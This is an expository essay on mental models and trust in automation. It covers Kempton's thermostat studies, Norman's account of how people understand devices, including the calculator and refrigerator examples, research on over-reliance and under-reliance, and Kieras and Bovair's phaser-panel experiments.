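# Mental Models and Trust in Automation: Norman's Account and What Later Research Made of It

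## What a mental model is, and why a wrong one can still work

A mental model is a person's beliefs about how a thing behaves or works, which they use to predict what it will do and decide how to act. The idea comes from psychology. Engineers and designers adopted it because people often operate machines whose insides they have never seen and need some picture of the machine to guide them. That picture is often wrong. The best-known study of an everyday device only partly supports the view that a wrong picture leads to bad use and that teaching people the right one would fix it.

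*Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) described two beliefs that Americans held about the home thermostat. Some people hold what Kempton called the feedback theory, in which the thermostat senses the room's temperature and turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace has one speed, so a higher setting only makes it run longer. Other people hold the valve theory, in which the dial works like a tap and a higher setting produces more heat per minute. Someone who holds this theory and comes home to a cold house will turn the dial well past the temperature they want, to get there sooner. With an ordinary furnace of the time, this doesn't warm the air any faster. Heating engineers therefore regard the feedback theory as simplified but right, and the valve theory as wrong.

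Kempton, an anthropologist, studied these beliefs by interviewing 30 Michigan households about energy in general. He then held eight more interviews, with 12 people, that concentrated on comfort and the thermostat. To study behaviour, he used records from 26 identical townhouses in New Jersey, where Princeton University's instruments had logged the thermostat setting every hour for two years. In one house the setting changed at about eight in the morning, at noon and in the early evening, when people get up, go out or come home. In another, somebody changed it at least hourly whenever anyone was likely to be awake, and the settings ranged from 61 to 85 °F. Someone who thinks a thermostat works like a valve would adjust it constantly in this way. But Kempton had no interviews from the New Jersey houses, so the link between belief and behaviour there is a guess, and he conceded that a family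 quarrelling over the temperature could produce the same pattern.

Kempton's clearest valve theorist was a well-educated man in his thirties whom he called Bill. Bill compared the thermostat to a car's gas pedal, which delivers more power the harder you push it. He thought electric mixers and taps were similar devices, but light switches were not. He believed that the person in the house keeps the temperature steady by finding the setting at which the heat coming in equals the heat leaking out. Although he had worked out this theory, he described himself as "ignorant" about thermostats. During the interview he came up with part of the feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace turned on and off by itself at night. Seven months later he told Kempton that he had forgotten this explanation and had probably gone back to his old habits.

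Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. No national survey existed, so he relied on three small samples. Two of his 12 informants gave the valve theory in full, and at least three more gave it in part. In Wales, researchers had interviewed the residents of 38 new houses, and 62% said that a cold house would warm up quicker with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have turned the dial past the temperature they wanted. The percentage depended on which questions about similar situations they had answered first, which suggests that many of them had no settled view. Kempton gave no separate figure for the feedback theory. He suspected that most people combine the two theories, but admitted he had no formal data for this.

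### Where the wrong theory works

Kempton then asked how well each theory serves someone who wants to be comfortable without spending too much, and the valve theory did fairly well. A valve theorist turns the heat up when the weather gets colder. This is pointless according to the feedback theory, but it helps in many houses because draughts and uneven heating leave some rooms chilly on cold days. On entering a cold house, a valve theorist sets the thermostat above the temperature they want. This also helps, because clothes, walls and furniture are still cold when the air reaches the right temperature, so a person feels warm sooner if the air goes above it for a while. A valve theorist also correctly expects a lower setting to burn less fuel, though the actual reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its shell.

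The feedback theory alone does not explain why turning the thermostat down at night saves fuel. One woman told Kempton that her husband would argue that it saved nothing, because the furnace would burn the same fuel anyway to reheat the house. He understood the thermostat correctly but had no theory of heat loss, so he reached a false conclusion that his wife had avoided. Kempton worried that converting everybody to the feedback theory might remove people's reason to turn the heat down at night, which would waste far more energy than they would save by leaving fewer thermostats on high.

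He still thought the feedback theory was better. People who hold the valve theory have to adjust the thermostat a lot, and if they want to know more, they must eventually abandon the theory, whereas people who hold the feedback theory can correct it by adding to it.

It is less clear whether constantly adjusting the thermostat also wastes fuel. Gentner's (2002) encyclopedia article, *Mental Models, Psychology of*, calls it an extremely expensive strategy, but Kempton's own follow-up does not support this. That study, *Homeowner's Models of the Heating System and Heat Loss*, drew on seven Michigan houses where researchers both interviewed the residents and logged the thermostat, which fills the gap in the New Jersey evidence. In one house, a woman named Jonelle lived with her mother, three grandchildren and frequent visitors, and the setting varied between 50 and 86 °F with no daily pattern.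 Somebody turned it up when the house fell to about 70 and down when it passed 80. Kempton had no evidence that this wasted energy. After a rough correction for the weather, the house used more energy the following year, when a new head of household left the thermostat at a single, slightly higher setting all day. This comparison covers only one house and the correction is crude, but Gentner gives no measurements for the opposite claim.

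Someone can explain a machine correctly and still act on a different model of it, so a single interview may not reveal what they believe. In her first interview, Jonelle correctly explained that the furnace comes back on when the house has cooled below the setting. She revealed only in the second, when the researchers could discuss graphs of her behaviour with her, that she also expected a high setting to produce a hotter kind of heat, much as one preheats an oven.

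Some errors never matter because nobody has occasion to act on them. Everyone in the seven houses who gave a clear answer thought that a house loses heat in proportion to the volume of the heated space, whereas an engineer would say the loss depends on the area of the outer surface. The two views lead to different conclusions about whether closing off a room with no outside walls saves fuel, but few American houses have a large room of that kind.

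How wrong the valve theory is also depends on the heating equipment. The power company BTU still lists the idea that turning up the thermostat heats a home faster among its *Winter Weather Myths & Facts*, but it also warns that raising a heat pump's setting by several degrees can switch on auxiliary electric heaters, which use a great deal of energy. For heat pump owners, then, a large increase in the setting does produce more heat. Newer equipment can also widen the gap between what people believe and how the machine works. Bremer, in *When mental models grow (c)old*, describes a study in which 14 people imagined living with a smart heating system that switched itself off because demand on the energy network was high. Seven wanted to override it by raising the temperature, changing the schedule or turning the smart system off. The participants tended to apply their old, inaccurate models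 to a machine that worked on new principles.

### A model that runs in the head

The idea that people carry models in their heads goes back to Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist. He spent part of the Second World War working on the "human factor" in military control panels and cockpits, according to the Science Museum Group's entry *Craik, Kenneth James William*. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) started from machines that predict things. One was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it adds together oscillations of various frequencies, and the sum rises and falls as the tide does at a given place. Craik said that the machine and the sea share a "relation-structure", meaning that the machine works in the same way as the sea for the purpose at hand.

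He proposed that the brain does something similar. It translates events into symbols, works on the symbols until it reaches new ones, and translates those back into an action or a prediction it can check against events. An engineer can therefore test a bridge design mentally and know that it will carry a train, without building bridges and running trains over them. A creature that carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and its own possible actions can try out alternatives, choose the best and react to a danger before it arrives.

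Craik added that any such model is bound to break down somewhere, since it differs from the thing it imitates. This partly explains why Bill's wrong model still worked. His gas pedal model is wrong about the inside of the thermostat, where he never looked, but it holds up tolerably for what he did with the dial. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators' model failed where they had to act on it. According to Gentner, they took a high reading for the reactor's coolant to mean that there was too much of it, and drew coolant off. In fact there was dangerously little, and what remained was turning to steam.

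Later psychologists have kept Craik's idea of a model that a person can run. Gentner defines a mental model as a representation of some domain or situation that supports understanding, reasoning and prediction, and illustrates it by asking whether you can throw a potato or a potato chip further. Most people answer at once, even if they have never thrown either. Such models usually compare amounts rather than give exact quantities. People can also hold two models that contradict each other. A beginner may explain a towel drying in the sun one way and a puddle drying up another, and never notice the contradiction as long as the two questions come up separately. Jonelle's two accounts of her furnace seem to be an example.

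### Two books with one title

Two influential books titled *Mental Models* came out in 1983 and began two lines of research that readers still confuse. Philip Johnson-Laird's was about reasoning. In his theory, people who hear a description build a model of each situation it allows, and accept a conclusion if it holds in all of them. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, give an example of how this goes wrong. Suppose that either Jane kneels by the fire and watches television, or Mark stands at the window and looks out at the garden. Suppose also that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most people conclude that she must be watching television. This does not follow, because the half about Mark may be the true one, and then Jane could be kneeling with her eyes shut. People miss this because their quick, intuitive models leave out what is false in each possibility. These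 models are temporary, built in working memory for the problem at hand.

The other book, a collection that Gentner and Stevens edited as *Mental Models*, dealt with what people know about particular subjects, such as electricity, heat, falling objects, and navigation by Micronesian sailors. Here a model is knowledge that a person may hold for years. One chapter compared people who think of electric current as water flowing through a pipe with those who think of it as a crowd moving down a corridor. The water group made better predictions about combinations of batteries, which they could picture as pumps, while the crowd group did better with resistors, which they could picture as gates. So an analogy can help people understand one part of a subject and hinder them in another, as Kempton also found with the valve theory.

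Donald Norman belongs to this second line. He is the psychologist whose account of how people understand devices has most influenced designers, and his chapter directly follows the introduction in the Gentner and Stevens volume. According to Schulz's *From Mental Models to Algorithmic Imaginaries to Co-Constructive Mental Models*, computer scientists who write about mental models almost always go back to Craik or Norman.

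### Automation, trust and reliance

A thermostat is a small piece of automation. In the textbook chapter *Automation*, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) adopt a broad definition of automation as a device or system that does all or part of a job that a person used to do or conceivably could do. This includes an autopilot, the word suggestions on a phone and a program that calculates insurance fees. Unlike a tap, automation gives its user the choice of whether to let the machine do the job.

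Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system act or following its advice, while trust is an attitude. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People tend to rely on automation they trust, but other factors also affect reliance. A driver who trusts a navigation app completely may still leave it off for a trip of a few streets because typing in the address is more trouble than it saves. The same driver, late and lost in a strange city, may follow an instruction they doubt because there is no time to check it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, cutting workload and avoiding risk among the reasons besides trust that people rely on AI.

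Reliance can go wrong in two directions. Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, as the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did when a faulty navigation system took them off course until the ship ran aground. Under-reliance means ignoring a system when it is right. Lee and See mention operators in paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. (In the older literature on automation the usual words are "misuse" and "disuse", which come from Parasuraman and Riley.)

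Researchers now count both errors case by case. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct help, which is under-reliance, and they gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The two percentages have different bases, so they do not quite show which error was more common. Under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer.

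A person relies on a system appropriately if they follow it when it is right and not when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that someone who accepts every suggestion from a highly accurate system may perform well but is only complying with it. To rely on it appropriately, they have to tell good advice from bad, and a sound mental model of the system seems the obvious way to do that.

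Understanding a machine better may not lead people to rely on it better. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for its users to understand completely, so their understanding may be incomplete just when they need it most. Kempton describes a husband who understood the thermostat but was ready to leave it on all night, while his wife, who had a simpler view of the device, wanted to turn it down. And a thermostat is simple, with one dial and a mechanism that engineers can describe in a few sentences. We need evidence to know whether better understanding improves how people rely on an autopilot, a driver-assistance system or a chatbot.

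## Norman's account of how people understand devices, 1983 to 2013

Norman studied memory, attention and skilled action before he took up design. He was also interested in human error, and at first he hoped that understanding it would help him teach people to avoid it. After the accident at Three Mile Island, he joined a group of social and behavioural scientists who tried to work out why the control-room operators had made such bad mistakes. In a new preface to *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman (2002) recalled his surprise when the group concluded that the design of the control room was to blame rather than the operators. If that is right, telling operators to be more careful does little good, and designers need to know how people come to understand a machine.

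### A machine and three models

Norman began *Some Observations on Mental Models*, his chapter in the 1983 Gentner and Stevens volume, by distinguishing four things that are easy to confuse. (A paper with the same title had appeared in his 1982 technical report, *Five Papers on Human-Machine Interaction*.) The target system, t, is the machine that someone is learning or using. A conceptual model, C(t), is a description of that system invented by a teacher, designer, scientist or engineer, and it ought to be accurate, consistent and complete. The user's mental model, M(t), is what the user actually believes about the system. It develops through use, and the user keeps changing it until it gives workable results. A psychologist cannot observe M(t) directly and has to construct a model of it, C(M(t)).

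In Kempton's thermostat study, for instance, t is the furnace with its dial, C(t) is the heating engineer's explanation, M(t) is whatever Bill believed, and C(M(t)) is Kempton's "valve theory".

The notation helps prevent two mistakes. A designer may assume that users believe C(t) because the manual explains it. A psychologist may write down a neat C(M(t)) and assume it matches what users believe. Norman insisted that the only way to learn what people believe is to observe them or run experiments. He also remarked that the models people bring to a task are nothing like the precise, elegant ones in the rest of the book.

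By then he had watched people use calculators, text editors, digital watches, cameras and video recorders, and had watched pilots fly. He had studied text editors at length and some of the other devices only informally. He came to six general observations about mental models:

1. They are incomplete.
2. People have very little ability to "run" them, that is, to work out in their heads what the machine will do next.
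3. They are unstable. People forget the details of a system, especially when they have not used it for a while.
4. They have no firm boundaries, so people mix up similar devices.
5. They are "unscientific". People keep up habits that they know to be unnecessary, because the habits take little physical effort and save thought.
6. They are parsimonious. People will do extra physical work to get out of mental planning, above all when the extra work lets them apply one simple rule to several devices.

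Craik described a creature that tries out its options on a small-scale model before acting. Norman's second observation was that people can do this, but only to a limited extent. He added that a mental model includes a sense of how reliable its parts are. People often felt unsure of things they knew completely and correctly, and they acted on that doubt.

### The calculator study

Most of the chapter's detailed evidence comes from Norman's observations of people solving a series of arithmetic problems on three kinds of hand-held calculator. A four-function calculator adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, and usually has a single memory. An algebraic calculator accepts a calculation in roughly the order one would write it. On a stack calculator, the user keys in the numbers first, separating them with the ENTER button, and then presses the operation. The participants thought aloud as they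 worked, and Norman recorded what they said and did. Afterwards he asked them about their methods and how they thought the calculator worked.

The people Norman tested all had reasonable experience with the calculators he tested them on. Even so, they seemed to distrust either the calculator or their own understanding of it. They took extra steps and avoided features they knew were there.

One woman using a four-function calculator told Norman, "I always take extra steps. I never take short cuts." She pressed the clear button several times before each problem. She also wrote partial results on paper instead of storing them in the calculator's memory, because she was not sure what the clear button cleared and feared erasing them.

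Everyone Norman watched cleared the calculator before starting a problem, although only the four-function machine needed it. They pressed the clear button several times, explaining that the machine sometimes misses a press, or that it has several registers (slots that hold numbers) and the later presses clear the other ones. The second explanation was true of the four-function calculator, which needed two presses to clear everything. On the stack calculator, people pressed ENTER more often than they had to. One person called this "just a superstition" but felt more comfortable doing it.

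The same uncertainty made people press the clear key too little in the middle of a problem. One person needed to clear the display but balked, not knowing whether this would also clear the registers. The three different clear keys on one of the algebraic calculators must have added to the uncertainty.

Norman thought the extra presses were a sensible simplification. To follow the exact rule, users would have to remember which machine they were holding, press CLEAR twice on the four-function machine and not at all on the others, and keep count. If they pressed too few times, they might carry an old number into the next sum without noticing, whereas pressing too many times would only lose them a fraction of a second. "Hit CLEAR a few times before you start" works on all three machines, even when the user's attention has wandered.

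A rule learned on one device does not always work on another. In his 2002 preface, Norman pointed out that turning the heat up all the way is the right thing to do in many cars. These cars reach the chosen temperature by mixing hot and cold air, and an extreme setting stops the mixing, so the car warms up faster. Someone who learned about heating from a car could reasonably, but wrongly, treat a home thermostat the same way.

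The woman's refusal to use the memory was a small case of under-reliance. She gave up a working feature, which was a greater loss than a few extra button presses. She did so less because she misjudged the machine than because she recognized, correctly, that she didn't understand one of its keys, and writing a number down was less trouble than losing it. A little more knowledge would probably have changed what she did, but it might not have reduced the extra presses, since some of the people who made them already knew they were excessive.

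The study also found a trade-off between ease of learning and the need to plan. The four-function calculator had one memory, so people had to plan where each partial answer would go. Many preferred to write down the partial sums and do the easy parts in their heads. The stack calculator was harder to learn, but Norman found that its expert users started keying in digits as soon as they saw a problem, confident that they could solve it without a plan.

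Watching people in this way can show how they cope with an incomplete mental model, but not whether a better one would have changed how they used the machine.

### What a mental model has to do

Norman then named three properties that any useful account of a mental model must cover, and he applied them to both M(t) and C(M(t)).

Part of Norman's account concerns what he called the belief system. A person's mental model reflects their beliefs about the machine, whether those came from observation, instruction or inference. A psychologist describing the model therefore has to include the relevant beliefs, even false or half-formed ones. For example, a psychologist who left out the calculator users' belief that a press sometimes fails to register would struggle to explain how they used the CLEAR button.

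Another is observability, meaning that the parts of the model a person can consult should correspond to what the person can see of the machine. A calculator user can see a zero on the display but not the contents of a hidden register, and the users' doubts were mostly about the registers.

The last requirement is predictive power. People must be able to use their models to make predictions, either by inference or by stepping through a procedure. The psychologist's account must also include the relevant limits of human thinking, or it will describe a user who foresees everything that follows from their beliefs. This requirement is in slight tension with the observation that people can hardly run their models. Presumably a model may meet it by predicting the next step or two, which is all the calculator users seem to have needed.

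### Designer, system image and user

In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) turned to what designers should do about this. He now called the designer's conception of the system the design model, and the mental model that a user forms of it the user's model. Between them he put the system image, which in this chapter means the physical system that the designer has built and its documentation, including knobs, dials, keyboards, displays, manuals, help facilities and error messages.

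Users form their model of a device by interpreting the system image, not from the design model, because the system image is all they ever encounter. A designer's clear idea of a product helps users only if the product conveys it. Norman therefore thought that the designer's primary task, in many ways, is to construct a system image that is explicit, intelligible and consistent. Since people do not always read the manual, the device itself has to provide most of that image, and perhaps all of it.

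The scheme assumes there is a sound design model to convey. That was a fair assumption for a refrigerator or a spreadsheet, whose designers knew how it worked because they had specified it.

In a footnote, Norman warned of confusion over the term "user model", and that confusion has lasted. He intended it to mean a particular user's picture of the system, but it can also mean the designer's picture of a typical user, or the picture an intelligent program builds of the person using it. He admitted to switching between the first two meanings in a single paragraph.

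Norman's favourite example of a good design model was VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program. It matched the way accountants and budget planners already thought about their work, because they could change a number and see the consequences appear in the right places. But its commands were cryptic and easy to get wrong. Norman used this to argue that designers should get the design model and the system image right first and worry about details such as command names afterwards. The example is imperfect, as he partly acknowledged, because many early users ran no other program, so they had no other commands to confuse with VisiCalc's, and they used it so often that the commands became automatic. Bad commands would have caused more trouble in a program that people rarely used.

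### The two gulfs

Norman's explanation of why people need a model of a device to use it starts from a mismatch between what they care about and what the device lets them adjust. Someone running a bath cares about the water's temperature and flow rate, but an old-fashioned bath has separate hot and cold taps, which control neither directly. The total flow is the sum of the two flows, and the temperature depends on their proportion.

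Norman writes V₁ = f(M₁, M₂) and V₂ = g(M₁, M₂), where M₁ and M₂ are the two control mechanisms and V₁ and V₂ are the variables they affect, so each variable depends on both controls. Suppose the taps deliver 6 litres a minute of hot water at 60 °C and 4 of cold at 10 °C, giving a mixture at 40 °C. To raise it to 45 °C without changing the total flow, the bather must turn the hot tap up to 7 litres a minute and the cold tap down to 3. A bather who adjusts only the hot tap must open it to more than 9 litres a minute, and the bath then fills a third faster than they wanted.

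Tap makers dealt with this in stages. First they ran both pipes into one spout, so that users could judge the result by putting a hand under the water. Then they made taps with a single lever, which the user moves one way to control flow and another to control temperature. People find the lever easier to use, and Norman considered it clearly superior, although he noticed that it hides the mechanism and is therefore slightly harder for a first-time user to understand.

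The mismatch creates what Norman called two gulfs, an image he credited to his colleagues Jim Hollan and Ed Hutchins. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and the physical actions the machine accepts, as when a user faces a row of unmarked buttons. The gulf of evaluation lies between the state of the machine and the person's knowledge of whether they got what they wanted. A user who presses one of those buttons and sees no change faces this gulf.

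A designer can narrow the gulfs by making the controls and displays fit the way users think, and a user can narrow them by learning to plan and interpret in the machine's terms. Experts and people doing very simple tasks don't need to make any mental effort, but other users have to do some planning, and a good conceptual model helps them do it. Norman compared the model to scaffolding from which to build bridges across the gulfs.

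### Seven stages of action

To look at the gulfs more closely, Norman divided an action into seven stages: one for the goal, three for carrying it out and three for judging the result. The revised edition of *The Design of Everyday Things* (Norman, 2013) kept the stages but shortened most of their names. The table below adapts an example from the 1986 chapter, in which someone has written a letter on a computer and thinks the printed draft looks wrong. On that word-processing system, the writer marked a new paragraph by typing a code into the text.

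| Stage in 1986 | Name in 2013 | The letter |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing the goal | Goal | Have a letter that looks right |
| Forming the intention | Plan | Change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs |
| Specifying the action sequence | Specify | Work out the editing commands that will replace each ".pp" with ".sp" |
| Executing the action | Perform | Type the commands |
| Perceiving the system state | Perceive | Look at the new printout |
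| Interpreting the state | Interpret | Recognise that the paragraphs are now blocks |
| Evaluating the state against the goal | Compare | Decide whether the letter looks better |

After typing the commands, the writer has to format and print the file before looking at the printout, and formatting and printing require another intention and another pass through the stages. In practice, one small improvement to a letter involves several nested cycles.

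Norman called his seven-stage scheme an approximate theory, and in two earlier talks he had counted four stages. People skip stages, repeat them and take them out of order. Sometimes they start from an event instead of a goal. An operator monitoring a plant may have nothing in particular to do until an alarm goes off, and must then perceive and interpret what is happening before forming a goal. When the operator acts and checks the result, they are also checking whether their diagnosis was right.

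The scheme is mostly useful for working out where a design causes users difficulty. A menu shows users their options, which helps them form an intention and specify an action, but it slows down people who already know the command they want. A fuller display helps users judge what has happened but may distract them while they decide what to do next. Norman concluded that design is a series of trade-offs, although he added that some designs are worse than others in every respect.

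### The refrigerator

Norman spent a sabbatical year in Cambridge, England, in a building where he could not tell which switch worked which light or whether to push or pull the doors. He noticed that people who had trouble with such things blamed themselves. This led him to write a popular book, *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, published in 1988. He later retitled it *The Design of Everyday Things* because bookshops were shelving it under psychology, where readers interested in design were unlikely to look.

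The book's best example of a misleading system image is a refrigerator that Norman owned, which he had already used in the 1986 chapter and kept in the 2013 edition. It had a freezer compartment and a fresh-food compartment, with a control labeled for each. Anybody would conclude from the labels that each control set the temperature of its own compartment. Norman explained that there was actually only one thermostat and one cooling unit. One control adjusted the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments, so turning either control affected both compartments.

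Norman asked his readers what to do when the freezer is too cold and the fresh food is just right. An owner who believes the labels will set the freezer control warmer and leave the other control alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cooling unit supplies 100 units of cold a day, with 80 going to the freezer and 20 to the fresh food, and that the owner wants 60 for the freezer and 20 for the fresh food. Suppose also that the freezer control sets the total and the fresh-food control sets how it is divided. Assume, generously, that the owner always turns a control by exactly the amount needed to correct the compartment it is named for. Each step takes a day, because the manual's instructions are to wait 24 hours after every change.

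| Day | What the owner does | Cold to the freezer (wanted: 60) | Cold to the fresh food (wanted: 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | Turns the freezer control warmer, which cuts the total to 75 | 60 | 15, too warm |
| 2 | Turns the fresh-food control colder, which takes air from the freezer | 55, too warm | 20 |
| 3 | Turns the freezer control colder, which raises the total to about 82 | 60 | 22, too cold |
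| 4 | Turns the fresh-food control warmer, which sends air back to the freezer | 62, too cold | 20 |

Each adjustment makes sense if the labels are true, but it also disturbs the other compartment. If the owner made every adjustment perfectly, the errors would shrink and both compartments would reach the right temperature after a week or so. A real owner overshoots, adds warm food along the way and forgets earlier adjustments. Someone who understood the mechanism would turn both controls at the same time, cutting the total to 80 and raising the fresh food's share from a fifth to a quarter, and would then wait one day.

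In 1986 Norman thought that a good description of the mechanism, stating which control did what, would probably make his refrigerator workable. Its instruction plate listed settings for "colder fresh food" and other purposes but did not explain what either control did. By 2013 he was less hopeful, writing that he was convinced he knew the right model and still could not set the temperatures accurately. He could not find out which control worked the thermostat, which one divided the air, or which compartment held the temperature sensor.

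The result depends on where the sensor is. If it is in the fresh-food compartment, the cooling unit runs until the fresh food reaches the set temperature and then stops. Sending a larger share of the cold air there makes the unit stop sooner, so the fresh food gets no colder and the freezer gets warmer. An owner could understand the mechanism correctly in outline and still be baffled by the result.

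Norman blames the refrigerator's labels for suggesting a false model, but the computer scientist Daniel Jackson, on his site Essence of Software, argues that the temperatures are hard to regulate because the refrigerator has the wrong controls. New labels such as "overall coldness" and "fridge/freezer ratio" would be accurate, but Jackson thinks they would not help at all. Norman, as a psychologist, tends to take the mechanism as given and look for a better way to present it. Jackson finds this reasonable for an old thermostat, which does its job well and cheaply once people understand it, but less so for software, where the designer can change how a program behaves as easily as how it looks.

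Jackson is right that the labels are the smaller part of the problem, though "not at all" seems too strong, since an owner with truthful labels would at least know to turn both controls together. Norman's own remedies support Jackson's point. Norman replaced the refrigerator with one that has two independent compartments, each with a control marked in degrees. He also suggested a cheaper solution, in which a computer chip would run a single cooling unit and a motorised valve so that each compartment reached its target. In both designs, the owner still believes that each control sets its own compartment, and the engineers have changed the machine to make that belief true.

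### What changed by 2013

In the preface to the 2013 edition, Norman sums up the changes as "Not much. Everything." He thought the principles had held up, but he rewrote the text, added two chapters on how companies actually develop products, and covered emotion, which the first edition had left out.

Norman also loosened his definition of "conceptual model". In 1983 it meant an expert's description of a system, which was supposed to be accurate and complete. In 2013 it meant any explanation of how something works, usually a much simplified one, which need not be complete or even accurate so long as it is useful. A mental model is then a conceptual model in somebody's mind. The meaning had begun to shift earlier. In a review of *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, the psychologist Dominic Massaro remarked that "conceptual model" was just a fancy term for a person's representation of a device.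 The later usage is easier for readers, but it gives up the distinction between C(t) and M(t) that Norman had drawn so carefully in the 1983 chapter.

Norman judges a mental model by whether it lets people predict the effects of their actions and work out what to do when things go wrong, so an inaccurate model can still be good. His example is the files and folders on a computer screen. The computer contains no actual folders, and believing that it does is usually harmless. But some material that seems to be on the computer is stored on a distant one, and if the connection drops, people find that they can see a document but cannot save it. They cannot work out why from their model. Norman wrote that a simplified model is valuable only while its underlying assumptions hold.

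By 2013, Norman had also expanded the system image beyond the device and its manual to include advertisements, salespeople, articles, websites and what people remember of similar products. This is a more realistic account of where people get their ideas about a device. It also implies that designers have less control over those ideas, because they have little say over what a salesperson promises or a newspaper prints.

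Norman considered the signifier the most important addition to the first chapter. The first edition had emphasized affordances, the actions that an object makes possible for a given person. Designers began using the word for arrows and labels on screens, which show people where to act but make no new action possible. Norman called such signs signifiers and decided that they matter more to designers than affordances do. A sink in a London hotel, for example, afforded draining but had no signifier to show how. After washing his hands there, Norman tried to pry up the stopper with a spoon and finally went down to the front desk, where he learned that he should push it down.

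### Where conceptual models stop helping

Norman wrote in 1986 that conceptual models are probably important only while people are learning a system or trying to find out what has gone wrong. He thought them essential for those purposes, but "expert users can usually do without them". In his later book, he wrote that people without a good model work by rote, which is fine until something breaks or a new situation comes up. A designer therefore can't tell much about users' understanding by watching them on an ordinary day, because someone with a good model and someone with a memorised routine may press the same buttons.

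He also doubted that designers could supply a good model for every kind of system. Doing so is easiest for a specialised tool with one task and one kind of user, such as a spreadsheet for accountants. Norman thought it became complex, "perhaps undoable", for a general-purpose system with an almost unlimited range of users, such as an operating system or a programming language. As a fallback, he suggested giving people different conceptual models for different uses of the same system. He did not explain how someone switching between uses would know which model applied.

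Machines that act on their own worried him for another reason. He enjoyed a computer game called Pinball Construction Set, in which players build pinball tables from parts. His four-year-old son could operate it with almost no training, but neither of them could build a good table. Balls got stuck in corners and the action ran too fast or too slow, and Norman wished for a more intelligent tool that would do what he intended instead of what he did. But he saw that if such a tool gave no sign of how it worked or what it was doing, its user would become a bystander watching unexplained things happen. He wanted intelligent tools to make their operations and assumptions visible, and he soon applied the point to aircraft in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989).

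Norman acknowledged that little evidence showed good models improve the use of complex systems. In a footnote to the 1986 chapter, he wrote that people had said a lot about the subject but accomplished little. The best publication he could name on how a mental model helps someone learn and use a complex system was a 1984 paper by David Kieras and Susan Bovair, who had tested the idea in experiments.

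## Does knowing how a device works help people use it? Experiments and doubts of the 1980s

For their 1984 paper, David Kieras and Susan Bovair of the University of Arizona explained a machine to one group, kept the explanation from another and compared the results. Norman had watched people use calculators but had not made such a comparison. Kieras and Bovair had noticed that people hold two strong and opposite intuitions. One is that understanding a machine must help somebody operate it better. The other is that the understanding is useless, since almost anyone can dial an overseas call and very few people know how the telephone system works.

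### The phaser panel

Kieras and Bovair (1983) describe the first two experiments in full in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*. Both experiments used a small control panel with a switch, a three-position knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. A computer behind the panel controlled the lights, and the user's goal was to make the last one flash.

Twenty people learned ten procedures by rote, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Another twenty had the same training after first learning what was supposedly inside the device. They read that the panel fired the phasers (beam weapons) of the starship *Enterprise* in the television series *Star Trek*. Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster and then to two accumulators, which stored it. The knob selected the main or the secondary accumulator, and pressing that accumulator's button discharged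 it into the phasers. One light showed that the booster was working and another that the main accumulator was, but the secondary accumulator had no light. This group studied a diagram of the system and had to answer every quiz question correctly before going on.

| Average result | Taught how it works | Taught by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Errors while learning a procedure | 0.44 | 0.93 |
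| Correct responses straight after training | 82% | 70% |
| Correct responses a week later | 79% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken a week later, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The model helped most where it gave a reason for a step that otherwise looked arbitrary, such as switching to the other accumulator when one fails. The model group learned the first procedure of this kind in about three minutes, and the rote group took six and a half. On seven of the ten procedures, the two groups' learning times did not differ reliably.

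The shortcuts were possible because Kieras and Bovair had deliberately taught some wasteful procedures. If the booster's light stays off when the power comes on, nothing further along can work, so the user can report the fault at once. The procedure they taught had the user set the knob and press the button before reporting it.

People took 19 minutes on average to learn the model, which then saved them less than 13 minutes of training. Someone who only wanted to get through the ten procedures would have finished sooner by rote. But after training, people who had learned the model remembered more and worked faster.

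Learning how the device worked also led to some mistakes. People in the model group were more likely than those in the rote group to give up without pressing the firing button because they wrongly concluded that the phasers could not fire. This accounted for 28% of the model group's errors (roughly 49 occasions) and 5% of the rote group's (roughly 15). The mistake resembles under-reliance, and it was more common among the people who understood the device better.

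Most participants in both groups mishandled one fault. If the main accumulator's light is on and the phasers still don't fire, the phasers themselves must be broken, so there is no point in trying the other accumulator. The model group could have worked this out from their diagram, yet about 80% of them tried the other accumulator anyway, as did 90% of the rote group. Norman observed that people have little ability to run their models, and this seems to hold even for a five-part model they had passed a quiz on.

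### Which part of the explanation helped

Kieras and Bovair suspected that the model group did better because they could work out the steps instead of remembering them all. To test this, they taught the model to five of ten new people and left all ten to discover the panel's procedures while thinking aloud. The people with the model first fired the phasers after an average of 7.4 actions, when seven was the minimum. Four of the other five found a route that needed only five actions, but they took an average of 26 actions to find it.

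On the first run, the model group needed 9.2 actions per fault and the rote group needed 23.1. A little practice made up for the missing explanation, and by their third run the rote group needed only 8.2, about the same as the model group on their second.

The two groups also talked differently. People without the model called the panel random or suspected the experimenters of changing the rules, and one was ready to throw it out of the window. Those with the model gave reasons. One man wasted two actions trying to fire with the power off to see whether the accumulators still held a charge, which was a sensible test if there really were accumulators inside.

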